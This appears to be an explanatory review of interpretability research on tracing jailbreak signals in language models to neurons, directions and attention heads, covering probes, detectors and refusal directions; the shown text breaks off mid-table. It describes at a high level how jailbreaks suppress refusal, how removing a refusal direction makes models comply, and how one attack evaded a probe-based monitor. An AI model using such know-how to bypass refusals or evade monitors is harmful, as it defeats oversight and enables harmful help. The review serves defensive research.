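# Tracing jailbreak signals in language models to individual neurons

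## What it means to trace a jailbreak signal to neurons

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. People keep finding wordings that get around the training. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, gives an example in which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refuse to help someone cut down a stop sign, but comply when the request is altered.

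A jailbreak makes the same request in substance as a plain prompt that the model refuses, so the model's computation must differ between the two. Outsiders cannot look inside GPT-4 or Claude, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run a plain request and a jailbreak through it, and record the internal numbers, called activations, in both runs. Activations also differ between any two harmless prompts, so a difference alone does not reveal a jailbreak signal. A useful definition of a jailbreak signal is the part of the difference that recurs across many jailbreaks and is absent elsewhere. Tracing that signal to neurons, the network's individual units, means finding out whether a small number of them carry it or whether it is spread over so many that naming a few explains little. If a few neurons carry it, developers could monitor them with little computation, and researchers could study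 what activates them.

Definitions of a jailbreak vary a little. Some cover only prompts, while *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) counts any strategy for "prompting (or otherwise manipulating)" a model into harmful tasks it would not otherwise assist with. Under both definitions, the model must answer a request that it would have refused if asked plainly. Prompts in "jailbreak prompt" data sets often fail both conditions for a given model, which causes problems later.

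### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens and 36 layers, according to its developer, Qwen (2025). The model turns each token in the prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which each layer then updates in turn.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the standard description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer adds to it twice. First, the attention block adds information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, which is the only way one token can affect another. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward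 block, processes each token position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token from those scores. A refusal often starts as a high score for a word like "Sorry".

Neurons belong to the MLP block. In Qwen3 the block computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), and then adds W_down h to the residual stream,

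where x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones. In Qwen3-8B the vector h has 12,288 entries, and each entry is one neuron. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) spells out the last step as a sum: neuron i contributes its activation h_i times the i-th column of W_down. Training fixes the columns, and the prompt only sets the multipliers. Whatever a neuron does for or against a jailbreak, it does by adding more or less of one fixed vector.

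*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron can add a negative multiple of its column. Take a neuron whose gate input is 2 and whose other input is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3, and the neuron adds 5.3 times its column. If the second input is −3 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. The statement "this neuron fires on jailbreaks" is therefore incomplete for a gated model, since the same neuron can push towards refusal on one prompt and away from it on another. Setting a neuron to zero, the usual way of switching it off, moves it to the middle of its range rather than the bottom.

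Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a 50-token prompt produces about 22 million activations, and researchers have to choose which token positions to examine. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines and counts neurons the same way; the largest model in that paper, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, has about 2.5 million. Some papers also call the 4,096 entries of the residual stream "neurons". Those entries are coordinates, and whether a single coordinate is a meaningful unit is a separate question.

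A claim about "a small set" of neurons needs to include a count, because percentages mislead at this scale. Five percent of the neurons in Qwen3-8B is about 22,000. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), a study of refusal in the smaller Qwen3-4B, works with 50 neurons out of 350,208, or 0.014%. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested sets as small as two neurons, and their set for one trivia dataset had nine out of 348,160. They also cite earlier work on safety neurons that needed roughly 5%. They call sets at both ends of this range sparse, though 5% is more than eight thousand times the share made up by two neurons.

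### Harmfulness, refusal and jailbreak signals

A harmful prompt may change three signals inside a model. The harmfulness signal marks the request as harmful, the refusal signal precedes a refusal, and the jailbreak signal occurs specifically with a jailbreak. Much early work assumed that harmfulness and refusal were a single signal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining activations at two token positions. One was the last token of the user's instruction, and the other was the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the closing markers of the chat format. At each position they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Harmful requests that the model answered fell near the refused harmful cluster at the end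 of the instruction, but near the answered harmless cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then reports an intervention on harmless instructions, each followed by a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model would normally answer "No". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction (the line from the average harmless request to the average harmful one) changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In the discussion under the paper's forum version, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, while a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers conceded much of this. They said their refusal direction may only bring out words typical of refusals, and that whether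 models represent declining as such is an open question. The objection doesn't undermine the finding that the two signals are separate, but it does weaken the case for calling one of them "refusal".

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall under jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. An idealised neuron for each signal would then behave as follows.

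| Prompt and outcome | Harmfulness neuron | Refusal neuron | Jailbreak neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | active | active | quiet |
| Harmful request, successful jailbreak | often active | quiet | active |
| Harmful request, failed attack | active | active | depends on what it tracks |
| Harmless request, answered | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| Harmless request, refused | quiet | active | quiet |

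The neurons a search finds depend on which prompts researchers compare. Most work on detectors compares successful jailbreaks with harmless prompts, so harmfulness neurons stand out and can be mistaken for jailbreak neurons. Comparing successful jailbreaks with plain refused requests largely cancels out the harmfulness neurons, but it doesn't isolate the jailbreak either, because the search also picks up every refusal neuron that is inactive when a jailbreak succeeds.

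Failed attacks are common, and they make a jailbreak signal harder to interpret. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to sort activations into jailbreak, plain malicious and normal prompts. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a linear classifier reached 99.3% accuracy from the sixth layer, yet attacks made with the same three methods succeeded on that model less than 5% of the time. The classifier probably detected features the attack methods leave in the text, such as odd strings or long role-play framings, since it can hardly have detected success when so few attacks succeeded. A neuron that tracks such features is useful for detecting attacks but tells us little about why attacks succeed.

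The term "refusal neuron" can refer to neurons with different functions. In *Perturbation Probing*, switching off 50 such neurons changed the format of the reply on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model still gave almost no harmful help. Those neurons affect which stock refusal the model uses, while something else determines whether it refuses.

### How studies score detectors and attacks

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of jailbreaks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate alone shows how good a detector is. False positives matter a lot in practice because jailbreaks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a detector that catches every jailbreak at a false positive rate of 5% also flags about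 50 harmless prompts for each one. *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the true positive rate that detectors reach with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score harmless prompts higher than jailbreaks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists an older detector with an AUROC of 1.000 against one attack on the model LLaVA and 0.056 against another. The detector's average over five attacks is a mediocre 0.73, which hides the reversed ranking on the second attack.

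Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. It depends on both the attack and the model. Gan and colleagues found that FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful text into an image, succeeded 91% of the time on LLaVA and 1% of the time on Qwen-VL. How often the model complies with plain requests matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 complied with 39% of plain malicious requests and 73% of disguised ones, so many of the "successful jailbreaks" on that model may have needed no disguise.

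### Grades of claim

Researchers use "localise" for results of very different strength. Cavus and colleagues argue for judging three claims separately: that neurons detect a behaviour, that they control it, and that they are its unique location. For jailbreaks, it helps to split these into five claims.

The lowest grade is that the signal is readable. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, must distinguish jailbreaks from other prompts using examples absent from its training data, preferably including new attack types. Readability is a property of a whole layer, because a probe on 4,096 coordinates can put a little weight on each of them.

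Selectivity is the next claim, and the first about particular units. The chosen neurons should respond to jailbreaks but not to the other rows of the table above. A probe trained on only those neurons should perform nearly as well as one trained on the whole layer, and clearly better than one trained on the same number of random neurons. Without the random comparison, the result is weak evidence of selectivity, because a signal that is spread widely enough can be read from almost any handful of neurons.

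Neither of these grades involves intervening on the model. To show that units are necessary, an experimenter switches them off during successful jailbreaks and checks whether the refusals come back. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers should not have that effect. The model also has to keep working on ordinary tasks, since damage that makes it produce gibberish can end a jailbreak too. Cavus and colleagues did not run that check in their own experiments and name it as the most important one to add.

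To test sufficiency, the experimenter instead copies the activations of the chosen units from a jailbreak run into a run on the plain request, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the refusal weakens. Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. For example, if two groups of neurons can each suppress refusal without the other, both are sufficient but neither is necessary. Switching off either group alone changes nothing, so an ablation study would miss both.

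The strongest claim is that the neurons are the only such set, and that the same ones turn up again with new data. Testing this claim means repeating the whole search on resampled prompts, other attack types and ideally related models, then comparing the lists neuron by neuron. It also means searching for neurons outside the set that would have done as well.

A set of neurons can meet the lower grades but not this one. Cavus and colleagues showed this for hallucination, meaning false answers, where an earlier paper had reported dedicated neurons. Nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B predicted false answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons. That difference is small, though statistically significant by their test. The selected neurons were also clearly not unique. Across three data sets,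 19 of 22 had close substitutes outside the set, with correlations above 0.7, and no neuron appeared in all three lists. Probes trained on one data set still worked on the others, so the signal was general even though the selected neurons were not. The likely cause is the selection method, and the problem is not specific to hallucination. The method uses a probe with a penalty that forces most weights to zero. When several neurons rise and fall together, such a probe keeps one and drops the rest, and small chance differences in the data determine which one it keeps.

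### The missing step

Most work on jailbreaks has reached only the lowest grade. Gan and colleagues write that earlier studies point to jailbreak-related signals in model representations but "have not localized them to a small set of neurons". They cite two such studies. Zhou and colleagues used classifiers that took in the full activation vector of each layer. *HiddenDetect* (2025), which covers models that accept images as well as text, compares the activations at the last token with a refusal direction. In one LLaVA model, it separated harmful and harmless prompts best at layers 22 to 24. That narrows the signal to a few layers, each of which still contains thousands of units.

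Work on whole layers has continued since. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) separates jailbreaks from benign prompts layer by layer in several model families, including Mamba, which has no attention. It adds to the evidence that the signal is readable but does not identify which units carry it. Gan and colleagues propose a set of units they call JailNeurons. They select these from the entries of each layer's output vector, so JailNeurons are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons of the MLP block.

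## Classifiers trained on whole layers

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Gan and colleagues cite two whole-layer studies, one that used trained classifiers and one that used a list of refusal words.

### Early, middle and late layers

Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the residual stream at each prompt's last token, at every layer of models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and the other was a small neural network with 100 units. They call these "weak classifiers". If a classifier this simple can separate the prompts, the model must already represent them differently.

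The classifiers first had to separate malicious questions, taken from three public benchmarks, from normal ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise unethical requests during pre-training.

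Zhou and colleagues then added jailbreaks as a third class. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the linear classifier got 31% right on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), 85% after the first layer and 98% after the third. Any classifier would score at chance on the embeddings, because the chat format ends every prompt with the same token, which makes the last-token embeddings identical. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless take the 31% as evidence that their classifiers do not overfit.

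For the later layers, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state and lists the words that would be most likely if the model stopped there. Between about layers 16 and 24, the lens gave words like "Sure" and "glad" for normal prompts, and "sorry" and "unable" for malicious ones. Base models showed no such pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose that early layers detect a harmful request, middle layers link that detection to refusal, and late layers turn the link into the first words of a reply. On this account, a jailbreak disrupts the link but leaves the detection intact.

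The evidence for the middle step is fairly good. Across seven chat models, those whose middle layers decoded to the same few words for most malicious prompts were harder to jailbreak (a correlation of −0.81 with attack success), although seven models from four families is a small sample. Intervening on the middle layers also weakened refusals. The only evidence for the early step comes from the classifiers. They show that early layers separate these sets of prompts, but not necessarily by ethics.

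### Refusal words as a detector

*HiddenDetect* uses decoded words to detect attacks on models that accept images. Its researchers listed 20 tokens that models tend to produce when they refuse harmful prompts. At each layer l, the method decodes the last-token state into a vector h_l, with one score for every token in the vocabulary, and computes the cosine similarity

F_l = (h_l · r) / (‖h_l‖ ‖r‖),

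where r has a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for all others. F_l is high when the layer favours the listed words. To choose layers, the researchers averaged F_l over six unsafe and six safe prompts and kept the range in which the gap between the two averages was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B this range was layers 16 to 29. The area under F_l across the range is the prompt's score.

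Averaged over four test sets, the AUROC was 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. The choice of layers mattered a lot. In one comparison on FigStep images, the AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50, which is chance, with the layers outside the range. The chosen range still holds 14 layers of 4,096 coordinates, or about 57,000 numbers per prompt. It is also unclear which signal the score measures, because about half of the listed tokens, such as "illegal" and "deadly", describe harm rather than refusal.

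Gan and colleagues retested HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.5, allowing at most 5% false positives. It caught 55% of FigStep attacks and about 34% of the attacks in each of two other sets. The different model and stricter measure explain some of the drop. Another likely cause is that they tested only successful attacks, since a detector that looks for signs of refusal should do worst when the attack has suppressed the refusal. The original HiddenDetect measurements fit this explanation. Jailbreaks produced weaker refusal scores than direct requests, and the scores peaked in later layers.

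### Unseen attacks and unseen data

Before looking for JailNeurons, Gan and colleagues ran a pilot with one linear SVM per layer on four vision-language models: MiniGPT4-7B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-pro-7B. The attacks were FigStep; JAMLLM, which makes small optimised changes to an image; and JailBreakV, a benchmark that mixes several methods. They trained each SVM to separate one of these attacks from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images. They then tested it on all three attacks, on MM-Vet, and on two harmless sets not used to train any SVM.

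Classifiers at nearly every layer were close to 100% accurate on the attack they were trained on, but at every layer, accuracy was below 80% on the worst of the six test sets. Each test set contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, so low accuracy can mean either missed attacks or false alarms. Gan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to irrelevant coordinates in the full vector and the limits of any single layer. Their later detector therefore uses selected coordinates from several layers.

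Classifiers trained on nearly any layer work on familiar attacks, and *GUARD-SLM* (2026) likewise reports that jailbreaks are visible at every layer of small text-only models. These results reveal little about where the signal arises, because information that one layer adds to the residual stream can stay readable in all later layers. For example, a probe that succeeds at layer 20 may be reading something that layer 5 computed.

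Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a probe can predict which attacks will succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods and had another language model judge each reply. Their probes read the state at the last prompt token, averaged over layers, before the model had written anything. With equal numbers of successes and failures, accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes for Ministral-8B were the exception and transferred better throughout.

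A probe in this design could succeed by recognising the attack method, though not by telling attacks from ordinary prompts, since both classes consist of attacks. On Ministral-8B the median method worked 26% of the time and the best one over 90%, so a probe that identifies the method can predict the outcome fairly well from that method's success rate. Such a probe would fail on new methods, as the probes in this study did. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. That may be right, but their probing results could also be explained by probes recognising the method.

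Newer models show the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes). He compared ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from the training datasets, with testing on a dataset left out of training.

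| Model | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench when it was not trained on that dataset, but only 43% of HarmBench, though both consist largely of plain harmful requests.

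Some detectors transfer well. The one proposed in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attacks on LLaVA. Probes can also be useful in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The training labels mark harmful content anywhere in the exchange, including the reply, so the probe can stop a jailbreak by detecting harmfulness, without a separate jailbreak signal.

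### What else a probe can pick up

A classifier uses whatever separates its training classes, and prompts from different datasets differ in many ways besides harm. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether their classifiers could distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude on similar topics. Accuracy averaged about 95%. The Claude prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens against 9.8, but the researchers could not establish that length was the reason. The malicious and normal prompts in their main experiment also came from different sources, so source differences alone could produce 95% accuracy there.

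*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for two probes at different depths. The layer 8 probe separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.87, but it separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.64. The layer 16 probe reached 0.93 on harmful versus harmless prompts and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. However, it blocked none of 300 prompts from a jailbreak attack designed to evade it, so even a probe that has learned to detect harm can miss jailbreaks.

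Fomin's probes could use the same shortcut, because 11 of his datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was enough to classify its examples. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried to remove this information by deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so it is difficult to remove the dataset information without losing some of the attack information.

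Sentence templates are another shortcut for probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had scored over 99% on the original requests, but they flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench as malicious. When the researchers rephrased these rewrites in a different style, the probes flagged only 4%. Alarming words also caused false positives, at rates between 40% and 80% on safe questions such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original data.

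Wang and colleagues infer that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness, but their result supports this only for probes trained on data like theirs. The training data contained no harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones, so a probe could fit it equally well by detecting harm or phrasing. The models classified the original requests almost perfectly when asked, so they have the relevant information somewhere. Probes trained on better pairs might have detected it.

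If a model accepts images, a classifier can learn to rely on whether a prompt includes an image rather than whether it is an attack. Gan and colleagues trained versions of their later detector on the same attacks but with different harmless data. When the harmless examples were multiple-choice questions about images, the LLaVA version flagged 35% of ordinary text prompts. When they were text only, it flagged 29% of MM-Vet's harmless image questions. They suspect that these versions had partly learned to detect an image or a restricted answer format. With MM-Vet as the harmless training set, the rate on ordinary text prompts fell to 2%.

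Any search for neurons that starts from a probe has these problems too. If the attacks have images and the harmless prompts do not, the neurons with the largest weights may be ones that respond to images. Matched prompts reduce this risk. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares each prompt injection with a "clean twin", the same conversation without the attack, so that the probe cannot rely on topic or format. On Qwen3.5-9B, a standard probe reached an AUROC of only 0.80 in that comparison. Jailbreaks also need to be matched with harmless requests in the same framing, since otherwise a probe can score well by detecting the framing.

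### Why high accuracy does not localise a signal

Even a probe trained on perfectly matched data could not show that a few units carry the signal. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, and the average for jailbreaks on each one is 0.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Suppose also that both distributions are normal with equal spread, and that there are equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. The best threshold on a single coordinate is then halfway between the averages, 0.05 standard deviations from each. It classifies Φ(0.05) = 52% of prompts correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

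When all the coordinates are added up, the two averages of the sum differ by 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6. The standard deviation of the sum is only √4,096 = 64, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The combined shift is therefore 409.6 / 64 = 6.4 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to Φ(3.2) = 99.9%. Accuracy is exactly the same for a layer in which one coordinate shifts by 6.4 and the others do not shift, because rotating the axes turns one case into the other, and a linear probe that can use any weights performs equally well before and after.

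The two cases come apart only when the probe has to work with fewer coordinates.

| Coordinates the probe can use | 4,096 shifts of 0.1 | One shift of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| All except the best 100 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 at random | 94% | 50%, or 99.9% if they include the right one |
| 100 at random | 69% | 50%, or 99.9% if they include the right one |
| The best one | 52% | 99.9% |

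A probe can exploit such weak shifts with little data. With 175 training prompts per class, a classifier that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights would label about 98.5% of new prompts correctly.

Real coordinates are correlated, which can raise or lower accuracy. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01 and all the shifts point the same way, the shared fluctuations no longer cancel, and the best possible accuracy drops from 99.9% to 69%. If half the shifts are positive and half are negative, a probe can subtract the shared part, and accuracy stays at 99.9%. The example therefore shows only that jailbreak signals could be spread out, and that whole-layer accuracy would look the same either way.

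Some measurements suggest that the jailbreak signal is somewhat spread out. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* reports that average activation sizes are similar for jailbreak and harmless prompts, with small, consistent differences across layers. Fomin also trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns so that it can describe each activation using only a few of them. He identified 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as dataset shortcuts. Despite their large weights, removing all 14 lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them.

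### What a sparsity penalty adds

Researchers who want a short list of coordinates often train the probe with an L1 penalty. Training minimises the classification error plus λ Σ|w_i|, where w_i is the weight on coordinate i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero. An L2 penalty, λ Σw_i², also keeps weights small but leaves nearly all of them nonzero.

Suppose two coordinates carry identical information and their weights must add up to 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one coordinate gets all the weight or both get half, so chance can decide which coordinates are on the list, as it probably did with the hallucination neurons. The L2 penalty is 1 if one coordinate gets all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so it favours sharing. The researcher's choice of penalty therefore partly determines whether a probe's weights look concentrated or spread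 out.

A sparse probe can still rule out an evenly spread signal. In the example with 4,096 small shifts, no ten coordinates can do better than 56%. If ten coordinates reached 95% on new data while random sets of ten stayed near chance, some coordinates would have to carry far more of the signal than others. That would be evidence of selectivity, but not of necessity or uniqueness. The penalty also doesn't protect against shortcuts, and may even favour them. If the presence of an image shifts a few coordinates strongly, the probe can use that shortcut while keeping its penalty low.

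Gan and colleagues compared SVMs with no penalty, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty on LLaVA, each reading all coordinates from several layers. They trained the SVMs on JailBreakV and MM-Vet, then tested them on JAMLLM attacks and ordinary text prompts, both new to the SVMs. With no penalty, the SVM caught 87% of the attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. With the L1 penalty it caught 73% and flagged 25%, and with the L2 penalty it caught 81% and flagged 22%. The L1 penalty forces the SVM to rely on few coordinates, but this did not help it find a more general signal, since it did worse than the L2 version on both measures. Their own method, which picks coordinates by how masking them changes the model's reply, caught 94% of the attacks and flagged 2% of the harmless prompts. It also uses few coordinates, so its advantage probably comes from how it chooses them.

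## Interventions on directions, learned features and attention heads

A probe can find a difference between jailbreaks and other prompts even when that difference doesn't affect the model's reply. To test whether it does, researchers change activations while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. They can change a direction in the residual stream, a sparse autoencoder feature, the output of an attention head or a single neuron. Much of this work began with studies of refusal.

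### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) started from a difference of averages. At a given layer and token position, with x for the residual stream,

r = (average x over harmful requests) − (average x over harmless requests).

The researchers computed this vector at many places in the model and kept the version that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Removing that direction, a test of necessity, made chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding it, a test of sufficiency, made them refuse harmless requests. But picking the best candidate doesn't show that it is the only direction that controls refusal.

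Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to look for other directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five such directions, all perpendicular to each other. Any mixture of the directions in a set also controlled refusal, as long as no direction had a negative weight. They call the region containing these mixtures a concept cone.

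Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test. Two directions are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard, although each additional one had a weaker effect.

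Optimisation can find directions that change the output but play no part in the model's normal operation. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adversarial text in the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions. But they had optimised the text to do this, and ordinary jailbreaks may not affect the direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal use different directions. They computed one direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets covered crime or hate speech, and others covered incomplete questions or tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar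 to one another than to the rest.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, but the wording of its refusals differed. The direction for incomplete questions, for example, produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths used for the main results, most directions pushed refusal of both kinds of prompt above 90%, which left little room for differences. But Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths, though the rise was somewhat slower for some types of refusal unrelated to safety.

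The paper explains the pattern with sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others appeared in only one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, so pushing along any of them strengthens the shared ones.

A rise in refusals also doesn't show which signal the experimenter changed. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, so they needed a follow-up question to tell the two directions apart. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Neurons that respond to requests about weapons may therefore not respond to requests about fraud, even if the model refuses both.

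The harmfulness signal survives some jailbreaks, so Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector. The detector checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. It flagged 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe content.

### How many coordinates a direction uses

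A direction spans one dimension of the residual stream, but it can have a weight on every coordinate. If a unit-length direction has equal weights on all 4,096 coordinates, each weight is 1/64. Masking any 74 coordinates would then remove only 74/4,096, or 1.8%, of its squared length, which would barely disturb the signal.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how weight is distributed across the coordinates of refusal directions in four open-weight models. They ranked the coordinates by squared weight and found that the top 51% to 54% made up 95% of the squared length. An intervention restricted to those coordinates kept most of its effect on refusal. They describe this as sparse, and as a sign that refusal lines up partly with the coordinate axes.

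However, half of all coordinates is close to what a randomly chosen direction would give. If its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the largest 55% of them hold 95% of the squared length.

| Share of squared length | Coordinates needed, equal weights | Coordinates needed, random normal weights | Coordinates needed, measured refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12% | about 10% |
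| 95% | 95% | 55% | 51–54% |

The measured directions are only slightly more concentrated than chance. As a further argument, Siu and colleagues report that a randomly rotated refusal direction has almost no effect under the same masking. But by their description, they rotated only the direction and not the activations, so the rotated vector is just another direction in the residual stream and would probably have little effect on refusal even without a mask. Rotating the activations as well would better test whether the axes matter.

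Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that the effect of a refusal vector was concentrated in fewer coordinates. They used patching experiments to choose which coordinates to keep, which let them account for what later layers do with each one. Across three models, they could drop 85% to 96% of the coordinates and keep most of the effect. Vectors computed by different methods also agreed on some of the important coordinates. This is better evidence that some coordinates matter more than others, but dropping that share in a model with 4,096 coordinates would still leave between about 160 and 610. The study also concerns refusal, and the coordinates that distinguish a jailbreak could be different.

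The number of coordinates doesn't determine the number of neurons either. Each neuron adds a multiple of its whole column to the residual stream, so a single neuron whose column had equal weights everywhere could by itself write the dense direction in the example above. Conversely, thousands of neurons could write to the same few coordinates.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks

To find which parts of a model write a refusal signal, researchers have to look at what each part adds to the residual stream. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each copying different information from earlier tokens. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to connect jailbreaks with particular heads and MLP blocks. It covered seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models.

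In Llama-2-7B, they gave every component c a refusal score

rs(c) = o_c · u_Sorry − o_c · u_Sure,

where o_c is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, and u_Sorry and u_Sure are the columns of the final matrix for those two words. A positive score means that the component directly favours "Sorry" over "Sure". One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to answering harmless ones. He and colleagues call them the refusal and affirmation signal heads. Among the MLP blocks, the one in layer 22 did most to favour "Sure".

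They then measured the two heads under each jailbreak. In the table, a value of 1 for the refusal head is its average on plain harmful requests, and a value of 1 for the affirmation head is its average on harmless requests.

| Prompt | How the attack works | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|---|
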